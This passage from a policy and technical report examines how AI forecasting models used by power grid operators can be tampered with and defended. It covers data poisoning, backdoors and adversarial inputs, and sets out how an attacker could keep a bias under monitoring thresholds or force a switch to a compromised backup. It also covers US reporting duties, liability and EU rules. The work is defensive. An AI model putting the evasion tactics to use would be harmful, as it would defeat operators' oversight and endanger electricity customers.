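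Clear definitions would establish what the standards cover, but not how much proof is enough. One utility's plan might require its forecasting vendor to keep a record of every retrained model, while another's might accept a yearly security certificate. Unless NERC says what the objective requires, both plans could pass. The present rules are more specific, but their specificity helps little when a provider cannot supply the required evidence.

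### Would the new series cover a hosted day-ahead forecast?

The drafts would probably still exclude day-ahead forecasts, because they keep the 15-minute limit and a false day-ahead forecast does its harm later than that. The proposed definition, as quoted by HSI, covers a service if its failure or misuse "would within 15 minutes of required operation adversely impact" the grid's reliable operation. A hosted five-minute forecast that drives dispatch would fit this definition much more clearly than the present one, because the new wording covers services as well as devices.

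The team had some freedom to go further because the project's scope includes risks beyond those in the existing standards. But removing the time limit could bring in many planning and business tools that have no immediate effect on the grid. Alrich, who criticizes much else in the definition, thinks the limit is as valid in the cloud as on a utility's premises.

A day-ahead service might still be covered under another category, for services that need protection because they connect to, support or are near a covered one. This category resembles the present rule for devices inside a security perimeter. If "support" includes supplying data, the category could cover a hosted day-ahead model that feeds the energy management system. If it means only a shared network or technical connection, a vendor that just sends a file would probably not be covered.

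For now, a utility that wants protection for a hosted day-ahead forecast has to negotiate it with the vendor. The Department of Energy published a voluntary guide to cloud security on December 1, 2026, with 56 lists of example controls for providers. Ampyx Cyber recommends giving these lists to vendors during procurement, but notes that the guide is not intended for regulatory use and does not resolve the questions about CIP compliance.

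## Which defenses work, and who recommends them?

No known defense reliably stops an attacker who understands how it works, but several make forecast tampering harder or limit the damage. In one load forecasting experiment, training a model on deliberately altered data cut its errors under attack by more than half. Comparing independent forecasts is simpler and probably more useful, because it can expose false data that look normal. US agencies recommend most of these defenses in voluntary guidance, but binding reliability standards require only parts of a few.

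### Checking where data come from

A utility first needs to know where its data came from and who has changed them. It can calculate a check value for each day's load record on arrival and store these values on a separate system. Before each retraining, software recalculates them, and a mismatch shows that someone has edited the archive. This would reveal the edit in the earlier example, where an intruder lowered the archived loads for hot evenings by 6%. Staff would have to log legitimate corrections, or every repaired meter reading would look like tampering.

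The most detailed US advice on this is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. Operational technology means the equipment and software that control physical processes. The agencies tell companies to find out where they store training data, who can change the data and how vendors use them. They also prefer designs in which the control network sends data out to the AI tool, so that the tool has no standing connection back in.

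As with data in transit, an attacker who knew about the check would falsify the meter or the weather feed instead.

### Comparing weather feeds

An operator with three weather vendors can use the median (middle) temperature forecast instead of the average. Suppose two honest vendors forecast 93°F and 95°F, and an attacker changes the third vendor's forecast to 80°F. The average is then 89.3°F, while the median is 93°F. The median stays between the two honest forecasts no matter how false the third is.

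The attacker can still move the median anywhere between the two uncompromised forecasts. On the hottest days, that 2°F gap corresponds to about 5,200 MW of load at PJM. Using the median also means that, on ordinary days, the operator gives up the extra weight PJM assigns to whichever vendor has performed better. The median fails if the attacker controls two of the feeds, or a source that two of the vendors share.

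Imgrund and colleagues suggest checking an AI weather model's forecast against a conventional physics-based one whenever the model predicts extreme weather, but they do not consider this enough on its own. One gap is that an attack that hides a heat wave would never trigger the check, so a grid operator would do better to compare the two forecasts every day. Imgrund and colleagues also note that weather models depend on the integrity of their data sources, and they would accept some loss of accuracy to reduce the risk from false data.

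### Testing inputs for implausible values

Simple checks for impossible readings, like the ones operators already run on real-time data, stop only careless attackers. Kortmann and Cramer's simulated attacker, for example, added no solar output at night.

Machine-learning detectors look for less obvious signs. Shi and colleagues built one for the large pretrained load forecasters they had attacked. Part of it hides the most recent stretch of the input data, forecasts it from the earlier data, and compares the forecast with the meter readings. Six small models each examine a different group of features, such as the time of day or the statistics of the forecast. A seventh combines their scores and accepts or rejects the input.

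When the detector rejects an input, a second program repairs it so the forecast can continue without a gap. The program finds a similar clean period in the same customer's history and uses it to decide how strongly to smooth the suspicious data.

Shi and colleagues tested the system on three energy datasets against two existing attacks. Their best version scored above 0.91 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms. Repair brought the altered inputs up to 83% closer to the originals. Detection and repair together took 8 milliseconds on average and 14.5 at worst, within the 16-millisecond limit for some control messages. This speed matters little for a day-ahead forecast, which an operator has hours to check.

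The results apply to an attacker who knows the general method but not its exact settings. An intruder at the firm that supplied the detector might know both. The repair also depends on clean historical data, so it would work less well if that data had been poisoned. The detector adds each input it accepts to the recent data it relies on, which may allow an attacker to gradually shift what it accepts as normal.

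False alarms are a bigger practical problem than you would expect from the F1 score, because real attacks are so rare. An operator that forecasts every five minutes makes 105,120 forecasts a year. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean inputs and caught 95% of tampered ones, then in a year with one two-hour attack it would raise about 1,050 false alarms and 23 true ones. Only about one alarm in 47 would be real. CISA advises companies to make this comparison before relying on such a system.

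More fundamentally, *Pseudo-Feature Padding* (2026) found that detectors that look for unusual data are unreliable at catching false measurements from grid equipment, because a carefully designed false reading has to obey the same physical limits as an ordinary bad one. Plausible false temperatures are probably hard to detect for the same reason.

### Training the model to resist altered inputs

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while it is still learning. For each training example, software calculates the most damaging small change to the inputs, and the model then learns to forecast correctly despite that change. With θ for the model's internal settings and y for the true load, training looks for the θ that will

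minimize the average of max (f(x + δ; θ) − y)², subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The inner maximum is nearly the same calculation the attacker made in the Swiss experiments. The model becomes less sensitive to small changes in any one input, but only for changes up to the size ε that the developer chose.

*Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) tested adversarial training against an attacker who blocks data instead of changing them. The forecasting software fills each gap with either zero or an average value, and the attacker chooses the gaps that distort the forecast most. Adversarial training generally reduced the resulting errors by more than 50%, but worsened accuracy on clean data by 1.0%. Training against gaps filled with zeros, which were more damaging, gave more protection but reduced accuracy more.

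In the same experiment, when gaps were filled with zeros, attacks that lowered the forecast were much stronger than attacks that raised it, but the training gave both equal weight. A grid operator might improve the method by giving more weight to attacks that lower the forecast, since low forecasts can lead to shortages.

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* retrained the vulnerable model that forecasts wind output for all of Germany. Against attacks meant only to make the forecast wrong, the retrained model's robustness score averaged 0.82, where 1 is very robust. Some attacks that aimed for a particular false forecast still succeeded, and retraining made the model less accurate when it was not under attack.

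Lost accuracy matters because it affects the operator's forecasts every day. In the 20,000 MW example, even half a percentage point of extra error is 100 MW, which the operator would accept to protect against an attack that nobody has yet confirmed on a real grid. Large models also take more computing power to train this way. Imgrund and colleagues think the method probably takes too much for the leading AI weather models, and Shi and colleagues warn that large load-forecasting models may learn to resist only the attacks in their training data.

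A good load model has to respond to the temperature it receives, because the feed is right on most days. Adversarial training can remove the excessive sensitivity of the Swiss models, but no amount of training can stop a model from responding to a believable false temperature.

Poisoned training data need a different defense. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* uses robust regression, which limits the influence of records that fit the general pattern poorly. This suits the paper's attack, which raises a random share of past loads. An attacker who knew about the method could alter loads consistently, for example on every hot evening, so that the false records formed a pattern of their own.

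Defenses against backdoors are at an earlier stage. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (2026) proposes one for models that forecast from several data series at once. For now, a buyer's best protection is probably to compare the purchased model with one from another source.

### Comparing the forecast with a simple model

A simple benchmark model can run beside the main one with little extra computing power. Tao's vanilla benchmark, a linear regression that forecasts load, is widely used and was also the test model in the robust regression paper. It is usually less accurate than a modern neural network, but the operator needs it only to notice when the two forecasts differ more than usual.

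Suppose the neural network's main forecast of the daily peak normally differs from the regression benchmark by a few hundred megawatts, and the operator investigates any gap above 900 MW. A backdoor in the neural network doesn't affect the regression, so if the backdoor lowers the main forecast from 21,200 to 20,000 MW, the benchmark still predicts 21,000 MW and staff investigate the 1,000 MW gap.

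The comparison fails if both models receive the same false data. To guard against false weather data, the operator should give the benchmark a different vendor's weather forecast, or use a benchmark based only on recent load. To guard against a poisoned archive, the operator should train the benchmark on a separate copy of the data.

Wide thresholds also leave room for tampering. Under ERCOT's planned rule on unusual load forecasts, ERCOT would have to explain a gap between forecasts at a peak of 80,000 MW only if the gap exceeded 3,200 MW. An attacker who knew the threshold could move the forecast by up to that amount without prompting an explanation, provided the models' forecasts had matched beforehand.

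### Watching forecast errors build up

Operators already record how far each forecast missed. A single large miss usually has an innocent cause, so the more useful question is whether small misses keep falling on the same side. The cumulative sum, a standard tool of statistical process control, measures this. Let e be a day's error, meaning actual net load minus the forecast, so that e is positive when the forecast was too low. Each day the operator updates a running total S:

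S today = max(0, S yesterday + e − k).

The allowance k stops ordinary errors from building up. The operator investigates when S exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose a grid with a 20,000 MW peak has forecast errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 500 MW, which is close to PJM's performance at the daily peak in June 2026. The operator sets k at 250 MW and h at 1,500 MW. An attacker then lowers the forecast by 500 MW every day.

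| Day | Error without tampering (MW) | Error with tampering (MW) | Running total S (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −200 | 300 | 50 |
| 2 | 400 | 900 | 700 |
| 3 | −400 | 100 | 550 |
| 4 | 300 | 800 | 1,100 |
| 5 | −100 | 400 | 1,250 |
| 6 | 200 | 700 | 1,700 |

The total passed 1,500 MW on the sixth day. No single error exceeded 900 MW, so the 1,000 MW of reserves covered each one. A rule that flagged only errors above 1,000 MW would not have flagged any of them.

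A lower threshold catches tampering sooner but raises more false alarms. The next table gives the average wait for an alarm at two thresholds, assuming that errors follow a bell curve and are independent from day to day.

| Amount by which the attacker lowers every forecast | Average days to an alarm, h = 1,500 MW | Average days to an alarm, h = 2,500 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 0 MW (every alarm is false) | 120 | 930 |
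| 100 MW | 48 | 200 |
| 200 MW | 23 | 60 |
| 500 MW | 6 | 10 |
| 1,200 MW | 2 | 3 |

With the lower threshold, the operator investigates about three false alarms a year. The higher threshold reduces that to about one every two and a half years, but a steady 200 MW bias then goes unnoticed for about two months. In practice, false alarms would be more frequent, because a badly forecast heat wave can produce errors in the same direction for several days.

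Small biases are hard to catch because ordinary errors hide them. Averaging over more days shrinks the random part of the error, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of days. If the random error on a single day is about 500 MW, the random part of a 25-day average is still about 500/√25 = 100 MW, as large as a 100 MW bias. It takes 100 days to reduce the random part to half the bias. By then the season has changed, and a model that retrains daily has changed 100 times.

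An attacker who knows the settings can try to avoid the alarm by keeping the bias below k, so that the total tends to fall back toward zero between random peaks. The attacker can also cause a single large error. An error of 1,200 MW adds only 950 MW to a total that starts at zero, which is too little to trigger the alarm, and the operator can calculate the error only after the damage has occurred.

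Error monitoring is therefore best suited to long, subtle tampering, such as an attempt to profit in the power market. CISA recommends statistical process control to find outliers, though its example is a system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. CISA gives no thresholds, so each utility has to decide how many false alarms it can tolerate.

### Human override and a forecast to fall back on

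Dispatchers can overrule a forecast that looks wrong, and they have information that the model lacks, such as a factory's plan to close for the day. But nobody can study each of the 288 five-minute forecasts made in a day. CISA warns that when an AI system directly influences control, a problem can escalate before staff notice it. It also warns that people who rely on AI can lose the skill to work without it. Among other measures, it recommends training staff to check the AI's output against other instruments and to respond if it is wrong.

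*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) recommends restricting AI that affects the functions of a balancing authority or reliability coordinator, and keeping a person in charge of the final decision. A group of control system suppliers and other specialists wrote the briefing. The International Society of Automation supported the group's work but has not adopted the briefing as its official position.

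Taken literally, that restriction could cover the machine-learning forecasts that PJM, MISO and ERCOT already use. But the briefing focuses mainly on generative AI, such as chatbots, which can answer the same question differently each time. It raises fewer concerns about deterministic machine learning, which always gives the same output for the same inputs. Determinism does little to secure forecasts, though. A deterministic model that receives a false temperature will give the same wrong forecast every time, which makes it easier for an attacker to plan around.

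A dispatcher who rejects a forecast needs another one. CISA tells companies to set thresholds at which they stop using an AI system and return to one without AI. For very short-term forecasts, the simplest replacement, such as ERCOT's assumption that solar output will stay steady, may be good enough. A day-ahead forecast is harder to replace because tomorrow's load depends so much on the weather.

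Sometimes an operator distrusts only one input and wants to keep forecasting with the others. *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (2025) tested wind forecasting models that adapt to whichever inputs are available. Training searched for the missing inputs that would hurt the forecast most and adjusted the models to limit the error. The models did about as well as the usual industry practice of filling gaps with estimates when data were missing briefly, and significantly better when data were missing for longer. An operator with such a model could cut off a suspicious feed for a day and lose less accuracy than by filling the gap with estimates.

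Attackers can also target the fallback. An attacker who knows that the operator switches to a second vendor whenever the first looks unstable can disrupt the first to force a switch to a feed the attacker has already compromised. The operator should protect and test the backup as carefully as the main forecast, and require a person's approval for any switch that will last more than a few hours.

### What the US guidance covers

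CISA's December 2025 guidance is the closest thing to a practical manual, though it is voluntary and was written for every kind of infrastructure. It also recommends that companies keep timestamped records of an AI system's inputs and outputs, run regular mock attacks on the system, and plan how to bypass or replace it after an incident. It notes that most international technical standards for AI were designed for office computing, not industrial control. It refers readers to a May 2025 information sheet from the National Security Agency and its partners on securing the data used to train and run AI systems.

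NERC's November 2024 white paper, which describes the models at MISO and PJM, is closer to grid forecasting but narrower. It covers real-time operations and excludes cloud services, the supply chain, and near-real-time uses such as planning. It therefore omits vendor-run forecasts, purchased models and day-ahead schedules, the areas where mandatory standards are weakest.

NIST plans to adapt its AI Risk Management Framework, a general method for managing AI risks over a system's whole life, into a profile for infrastructure companies. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced this work in April and listed what the profile should address, including resistance to adversarial attacks, fail-safe operation and "graceful degradation," meaning that a system under stress loses performance gradually instead of failing all at once. Its examples include hardening plant monitoring systems against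 hostile inputs, but not load, wind or solar forecasting. NIST has invited companies to help develop the profile and does not appear to have published a draft.

Three other NIST documents are also still drafts:

- Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, define the types of attack and describe ways to reduce their effects. NIST is taking comments until December 18, 2026. The draft calls AI systems "SI systems," following the September executive order.
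- NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) is in its fourth revision, and comments closed on November 30. The revision expands the advice on keeping track of equipment and monitoring networks, but NIST's summary of the changes does not mention AI.
- A Cyber AI Profile, which NIST released as a preliminary draft to show the direction of its technical content.

The Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security also published papers on AI risks to infrastructure in 2024, under an October 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The papers were never binding on utilities, and CISA's newer guidance is a better starting point for a forecasting team.

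These documents recommend the same general approach, which is to protect the data, test the model, keep people involved and have a backup. The utility must still make the difficult choices, such as how large a gap between two forecasts should trigger an investigation. A large grid operator can work this out from years of its own forecast errors, but a small utility may not have the staff to do so.

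The table compares the voluntary advice with the reliability standards described in earlier sections.

| Defense | Who recommends it | Does a binding reliability standard require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking where data come from | CISA | In part. CIP-010 requires source checks for most software on high- and medium-impact systems, and CIP-012 protects real-time data between control centers. Neither covers the origin of training data or weather forecasts |
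| Comparing weather feeds | Imgrund and colleagues, for AI weather models | No |
| Testing inputs for implausible values | CISA, as part of anomaly detection | For real-time data only, under TOP-010 and IRO-018 |
| Training the model to resist altered inputs | Sheh and Stanley call for resistance to attacks but do not specify a method | No |
| Comparing the forecast with a simple model | CISA indirectly, by advising staff to check AI output against other instruments | No |
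| Watching forecast errors | CISA, through statistical process control | No |
| Human override | CISA and *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* | None specific to forecasts |
| Falling back to another forecast | CISA, and Sheh and Stanley in general terms | No. CIP-009 requires backups for restoring a covered system, but not a second forecast |

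## Who must report a tampered forecast, and who bears the cost?

The utility that used the tampered forecast has nearly all the reporting duties, and its customers would probably pay most of the cost. The vendor normally has no duty to report to a grid regulator, and its contract may limit its liability to a year's fees. Much of this is untested because there is no confirmed case of such tampering.

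Suppose a utility that acts as its own balancing authority pays $300,000 a year for a hosted day-ahead wind forecast. An intruder on the vendor's computers raises that forecast by 1,200 MW for the evening hours of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Each evening the utility expects a net load of 20,000 MW, but the actual net load is 21,200 MW. It notices too late to start slower plants, so it buys 1,200 MW of emergency power for four hours at $1,000 per megawatt-hour. With a correct forecast, it could have generated the same power for $60 per megawatt-hour. Over three days it buys 14,400 megawatt-hours, at an extra cost of about $13.5 million. No customer loses power. On Thursday morning the vendor finds the intrusion and tells the utility.

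### Four reporting duties

The Government Accountability Office counted 19 federal cybersecurity regulations for the energy sector in July 2026. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), only two of them, NERC's CIP-008 and the Department of Energy's form DOE-417, require incident reports. NERC's EOP-004 separately requires reports of grid disturbances, and the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will add a fourth reporting requirement once its final rule takes effect.

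| Duty | Closest trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does this case meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-008 | Compromise of a protected system, or an attempt | One hour after the utility determines there was a compromise, or the end of the next day for an attempt | E-ISAC and CISA | Probably not |
| DOE-417 | Cyber event that could affect adequacy or reliability | Six hours | DOE | Probably, though the definition is unclear |
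| EOP-004 | Physical effects, such as cutting off 100 MW of customers | 24 hours or the end of the next business day, whichever is later | NERC and others named in the utility's plan | No |
| CIRCIA | Qualifying cyber incident | 72 hours after reasonably believing it occurred | CISA | Not yet in force |

The reporting duty in NERC's CIP-008-6, now in force, covers high- and medium-impact systems and the systems that control electronic access to them. A slightly corrected version, CIP-008-7, will replace it in July 2028 with the same deadlines. A hosted day-ahead forecast normally fails the 15-minute test, so the vendor's computers are probably not a BES Cyber System. The false file also arrived through an approved connection, and the utility's own software worked as designed. The utility could therefore reasonably decide that nobody had compromised a protected system.

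If the intruder also tried to get from the vendor's network into the utility's control center, the utility would have to report the attempt even if it failed. But each utility writes its own criteria for what counts as an attempt. CIP-003 requires a utility with only low-impact systems to report actual compromises but not attempts.

Utilities file very few of these reports. Ampyx Cyber cites NERC's count of sixteen in the first four years of CIP-008-6, none involving an incident serious enough for the one-hour deadline. NERC received only one in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026). NERC has a project to revise the threshold, but *Standards Announcement Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold* (2025) said the project was not a high priority. According to the drafting team's May 2025 meeting notes, companies had not classed some events as compromises because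 they did not affect the Bulk Electric System. A utility could treat the three-day case the same way, since the grid stayed within its normal limits.

Form DOE-417 fits the case best because it isn't limited to BES Cyber Systems. Its eleventh criterion is a cyber event that "could potentially impact electric power system adequacy or reliability." Three evenings of emergency purchases seem to meet that criterion. But DOE's instructions define a cyber event as a disruption of the electrical or communication system caused by unauthorized access, and a utility could argue that emergency purchases are not a disruption. Filing is the safer choice because the criterion requires only a potential effect.

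DOE's form also sets the deadline at six hours from "the incident," not from its discovery. Under a literal reading, the deadline for Monday's tampering passed more than two days before anyone knew about it. But the form counts the 72 hours for a final report from the detection that a criterion was met, so a utility that filed within six hours of the vendor's call would have a good defense. The form expires on May 31, 2027, which gives DOE a chance to fix the wording.

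Balancing authorities and utilities must file reports with DOE, but vendors are not on DOE's list of required filers. A computer office that supports a balancing authority may file under this criterion in place of the authority's emergency staff. An outside vendor might qualify as such an office, but it would not have to file.

NERC's *EOP-004-4* does not require a report for a cyberattack, forecast error or emergency purchase on its own. In most of the country, a balancing authority must report a sudden loss of 2,000 MW of generation, but the standard excludes losses due to weather patterns at plants such as wind farms. Wind power that existed only in a false forecast would not count as lost generation either. The utility would have to report if it cut off at least 100 MW of firm load, meaning customers with no agreement to accept interruptions, or publicly appealed for people to use less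 power. Either step would also require a DOE-417 report within one hour, whatever the cause.

The American Public Power Association reports that FERC has approved the next version, EOP-004-5. It adds a reporting trigger for sudden losses at solar, wind and battery plants, measured over 30 seconds, so it would not cover this case either.

The final CIRCIA rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, CIRCIA does not require the utility or the vendor to report anything, though either can voluntarily tell CISA about the attack. The separate CIP-008 duty to notify CISA already applies to incidents that meet that standard's trigger.

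CISA's April 2024 proposal would cover utilities that already have to report under the CIP standards or DOE-417. The utility would have to decide whether the false forecast seriously affected its operations, which is debatable. If the rule covered the vendor, its duty to report would be clearer, because someone broke into its computers and changed its product. The proposal would cover many companies in critical infrastructure sectors that are too large to count as small businesses, but a small forecasting firm could be exempt. The final text may differ, since many commenters asked CISA to narrow the scope. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said officials had put "a lot of attention" into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

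A DOE-417 report of a compromise or attempted compromise also satisfies CIP-008 if the utility checks the boxes to share it with E-ISAC and CISA. In this case, the utility could check those boxes voluntarily. If it doesn't, the report may reach only DOE, and the vendor's other customers may not get a warning.

### How an attack becomes an ordinary forecast error

These deadlines don't help if nobody recognizes the attack. At the end of Monday, the utility's records show that the wind forecast was 1,200 MW too high. An analyst may write "wind lower than expected" and investigate no further. The error monitoring described earlier could raise an alarm by Tuesday evening, but a faulty model or a stalled weather front would trigger the same alarm.

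To find the cause, an investigator has to reconstruct how the vendor produced the forecast. That requires at least five records.

| Record | Who normally has it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast as delivered, with its arrival time | Utility | What the utility actually used |
| The weather and plant data given to the model | Vendor | False inputs |
| A copy of the trained model used that day | Vendor | A replaced or poisoned model |
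| Logins and file changes | Vendor or its cloud provider | Who could have altered the forecast |
| Manual adjustments | Utility | Changes by the utility's own staff |

Suppose the delivered forecast for 6 p.m. on Monday was 4,200 MW of wind, and actual output was 3,000 MW. The investigator runs the saved model on the saved inputs. If the model forecasts 3,000 MW, the extra 1,200 MW entered after the model finished, and the investigator may be able to identify who added it from the login records.

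If the model again produces 4,200 MW, the investigator compares the saved inputs with the weather supplier's own copy. A mismatch means the data changed on the way to the model. If the two copies match, the cause could be an ordinary weather error, a poisoned model or a break-in at the weather supplier. Comparing the results with another model and another supplier's forecast would help, but might not identify the cause.

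CIP-008 requires utilities to keep records of reportable incidents and attempts, but a utility may need those records to discover an incident in the first place. For a tampered forecast, the most useful records belong to the vendor, which the standard does not bind. If the vendor overwrites its model every day and deletes its inputs after a week, investigators a month later could not tell whether tampering or bad weather caused a forecast error. The utility's contract would have to require the vendor to keep both for longer.

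### Fines are likely to be small

NERC could fine the utility if the investigation uncovered a violation, such as an unpatched server or a missed CIP-008 report, but not just for using a false forecast, because no reliability standard requires the forecast to be right. Federal law allows penalties of more than $1 million per day for each violation, but most are far smaller. RTO Insider's *Standards/Programs* page mentions combined penalties of $246,000 for two utilities. One of the largest, in 2019, was $10 million for 127 violations of the CIP standards by a company that press reports identified as Duke Energy.

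A utility that fails to file DOE-417 faces a civil penalty of up to $12,531 per day for each violation. Filing ten days late could cost it about $125,000, less than 1% of the emergency power bill. When E&E News published *‘Cyber event’ disrupted U.S. grid networks* several years ago, DOE had never penalized anyone over the form.

FERC's rule against market manipulation applies to any entity, including companies outside NERC's registry. If a trader altered the forecast to profit from the price spike, FERC could order the trader to give up the profits and pay a penalty. It would first have to identify the trader, which would be difficult if the attack came from abroad.

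### Who pays for the emergency power?

The utility pays its neighbors first. Outside the regional markets, some wind farm owners may also owe the utility money. Under the standard transmission tariff from FERC's Order No. 890, a plant that delivers less than it scheduled pays an imbalance charge. For most of a large shortfall, a wind farm pays 110% of the utility's incremental cost, which is the cost of the last power the utility had to obtain. FERC exempts wind and solar plants from the highest rate, 125%.

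A wind farm that scheduled 200 MW using the same false forecast but delivered 150 MW would owe roughly $55,000 an hour if the incremental cost were $1,000 per MWh. The owner could argue that the attack was an event beyond its control under the tariff's force majeure clause. There appears to be no decision on whether a hacked forecast would qualify.

In a regional market, power sellers and buyers settle deviations from their schedules at real-time prices, and the grid operator charges market participants for the extra plants it had to start. The operator bears none of the cost; utilities and retail suppliers pay it and try to recover it from their customers.

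Most states let a regulated utility pass the cost of purchased power on to customers if it acted prudently. A state commission would judge this by what a reasonable company would have done with the information available at the time. The commission might allow Monday's $4.5 million because the utility had no warning. It might reject Wednesday's $4.5 million if the alarm had sounded on Tuesday and nobody had checked another vendor's forecast, and shareholders would then bear that part. A city-owned utility or cooperative has no outside shareholders, so its customers or members would eventually bear the cost either way.

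An investor-owned utility cannot simply add a penalty to its rates, because FERC's accounting system keeps penalties out of ordinary operating expenses. Regional grid operators are nonprofits with no shareholders to absorb a fine, and FERC said in 2008 that they could ask, case by case, to recover reliability penalties from market participants.

### What the vendor owes

Forecasting contracts are mostly confidential, but software vendors commonly limit their liability to the fees from the previous 12 months. Amazon Web Services uses this limit in its standard customer agreement, which also excludes lost profits and indirect damages. Under the same terms, the forecasting vendor would owe at most $300,000, or about 2% of the utility's loss. If no insurer paid and the commission let the utility recover the rest through rates, the utility's customers would pay the other $13.2 million.

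The vendor might further reduce what it owes by arguing that emergency power is an indirect loss. A buyer can negotiate a higher limit for data breaches, but such clauses often cover stolen personal data, and here the attacker changed a forecast and stole nothing. The buyer should therefore name false forecasts and replacement power in the contract.

Courts sometimes set aside a contract's liability limit for gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake. Delta Air Lines is making this argument in a lawsuit against the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update disrupted its flights in July 2024. Delta puts its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike has said the contract limits its liability to a small fraction of that. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta's gross negligence claim proceed. That case involves a vendor's own faulty update. A utility suing a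 hacked forecasting vendor would instead have to prove that the vendor's security was extremely careless.

### If customers lose power

The utility's liability would matter more if the false forecast had led to rotating outages. Utility tariffs often bar customers from claiming damages for an outage unless the utility was grossly negligent. Even if it was, some victims may have no claim. After a jury found Con Edison grossly negligent in New York City's 1977 blackout, the state's highest court ruled in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985) that the company owed nothing to a tenant who fell on a dark staircase. The landlord, not the tenant, was Con Edison's customer for the building's common areas.

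Regional grid operators have similar protection. FERC has let several of them, including MISO, use their tariffs to limit their liability to gross negligence or intentional misconduct. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which protects it from most lawsuits for damages. A business that lost a day's production because ERCOT used a falsified forecast probably could not recover its loss from ERCOT in court.

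### Would insurance cover it?

Cyber insurance often pays for an investigation and for income lost while computers are down. Some policies extend this to a supplier's computers. But the vendor's service never stopped in the three-day case, so an insurer could argue there was no outage to cover. The utility would need a policy that covers losses from relying on corrupted data, including the cost of replacement power.

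Insurers may also refuse to pay for attacks by foreign governments. Since March 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its stand-alone cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that an older war exclusion did not let insurers refuse to pay the drug company Merck for losses from the 2017 NotPetya malware. The newer exclusions are more specific, so that ruling may not help a utility. There appears to be no public record of an insurance claim over a falsified grid forecast.

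## How do the European Union, Britain and Australia assign the same duties?

The European Union, Britain and Australia all make grid companies responsible for the systems they depend on, as North America does. They differ mainly in how they treat vendors. EU law can place duties directly on a forecasting vendor, and a British bill would let regulators do the same. Australian law covers only some vendors, but Australia's market operator tests the forecasts that wind and solar plants submit, before and during use.

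### Is a forecast a "safety component" under the EU's AI Act?

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places most of its duties on "high-risk" AI systems, which include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. A vendor whose model fell into this category would have to meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Where appropriate, the vendor would also have to guard against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained models and inputs designed to cause mistakes, none of which NERC's CIP standards mention.

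The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but now start on December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment that delayed them began as a 2025 proposal, and Parliament adopted it in June 2026 to allow time for the necessary standards, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that it took effect on July 27.

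The argument for including forecasts starts from the Act's definition of a safety component, as adopted in 2024: a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A false five-minute forecast can cause power plants to receive the wrong instructions within minutes. If that led to outages during a freeze, people could die.

The argument against treating forecasts as safety components relies on the Act's preamble, which describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in data centers. A grid operator needs a forecast to run the grid, so a forecast looks more like an ordinary operating input. Forecast errors also cause harm only indirectly, after reserves and the operator's other measures have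 failed.

The second argument is stronger for a day-ahead forecast, because the operator has many chances to correct it. The five-minute forecast is less clear-cut. A model that sets how much reserve to hold, like the risk predictor at MISO, may fit the category best, since reserves exist to protect the grid when something else fails.

Whether the Act applies also depends on the type of model. Commission guidelines from February 2025 exclude some basic prediction methods from the Act's definition of AI, so a simple regression might fall outside the Act even if a neural network doing the same job did not.

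If a forecast does count as high-risk, the Act binds the vendor wherever it is based, as long as the model's output is used in the EU. A grid operator that builds its own model takes on the vendor's duties. If the vendor's original compliance assessment describes how retraining will change the model, those changes do not require a new assessment.

### NIS2 makes grid companies manage their suppliers

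NIS2 (Directive 2022/2555), the EU's general cybersecurity law for essential industries, applies to most medium and large electricity companies, including grid operators and power producers. They must take proportionate measures to protect the computer systems they use for their operations or services. This duty has no equivalent of NERC's 15-minute limit, so it can cover a day-ahead forecasting server on a corporate network.

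Companies must also consider the security of their direct suppliers, including how those suppliers develop software. Senior managers must approve the security measures, and national law can hold them liable for failures. For the largest companies, the maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

NIS2 also regulates cloud providers directly. A hosted forecasting service might count as one, but this is debatable because its customers buy a forecast and do not manage any computing resources. A small vendor would usually be exempt either way.

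NIS2 is too general. It does not explicitly require grid operators to check a model's training data or compare two weather feeds. Each member state also writes and enforces its own version, so two operators in different countries could buy the same forecast and face different expectations.

### The electricity network code can reach the vendor

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1366* (2024), known as the network code on cybersecurity, sets more specific rules for electricity. It covers cyberattacks that could disrupt electricity flows between countries. National authorities will identify "high-impact" and "critical-impact" companies, which must then protect their most important processes and everything those processes depend on.

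The code defines an asset as any information, software or hardware that has value to an organization. A trained model and its training data can therefore be assets in their own right, whereas NERC's standards treat them as part of a device.

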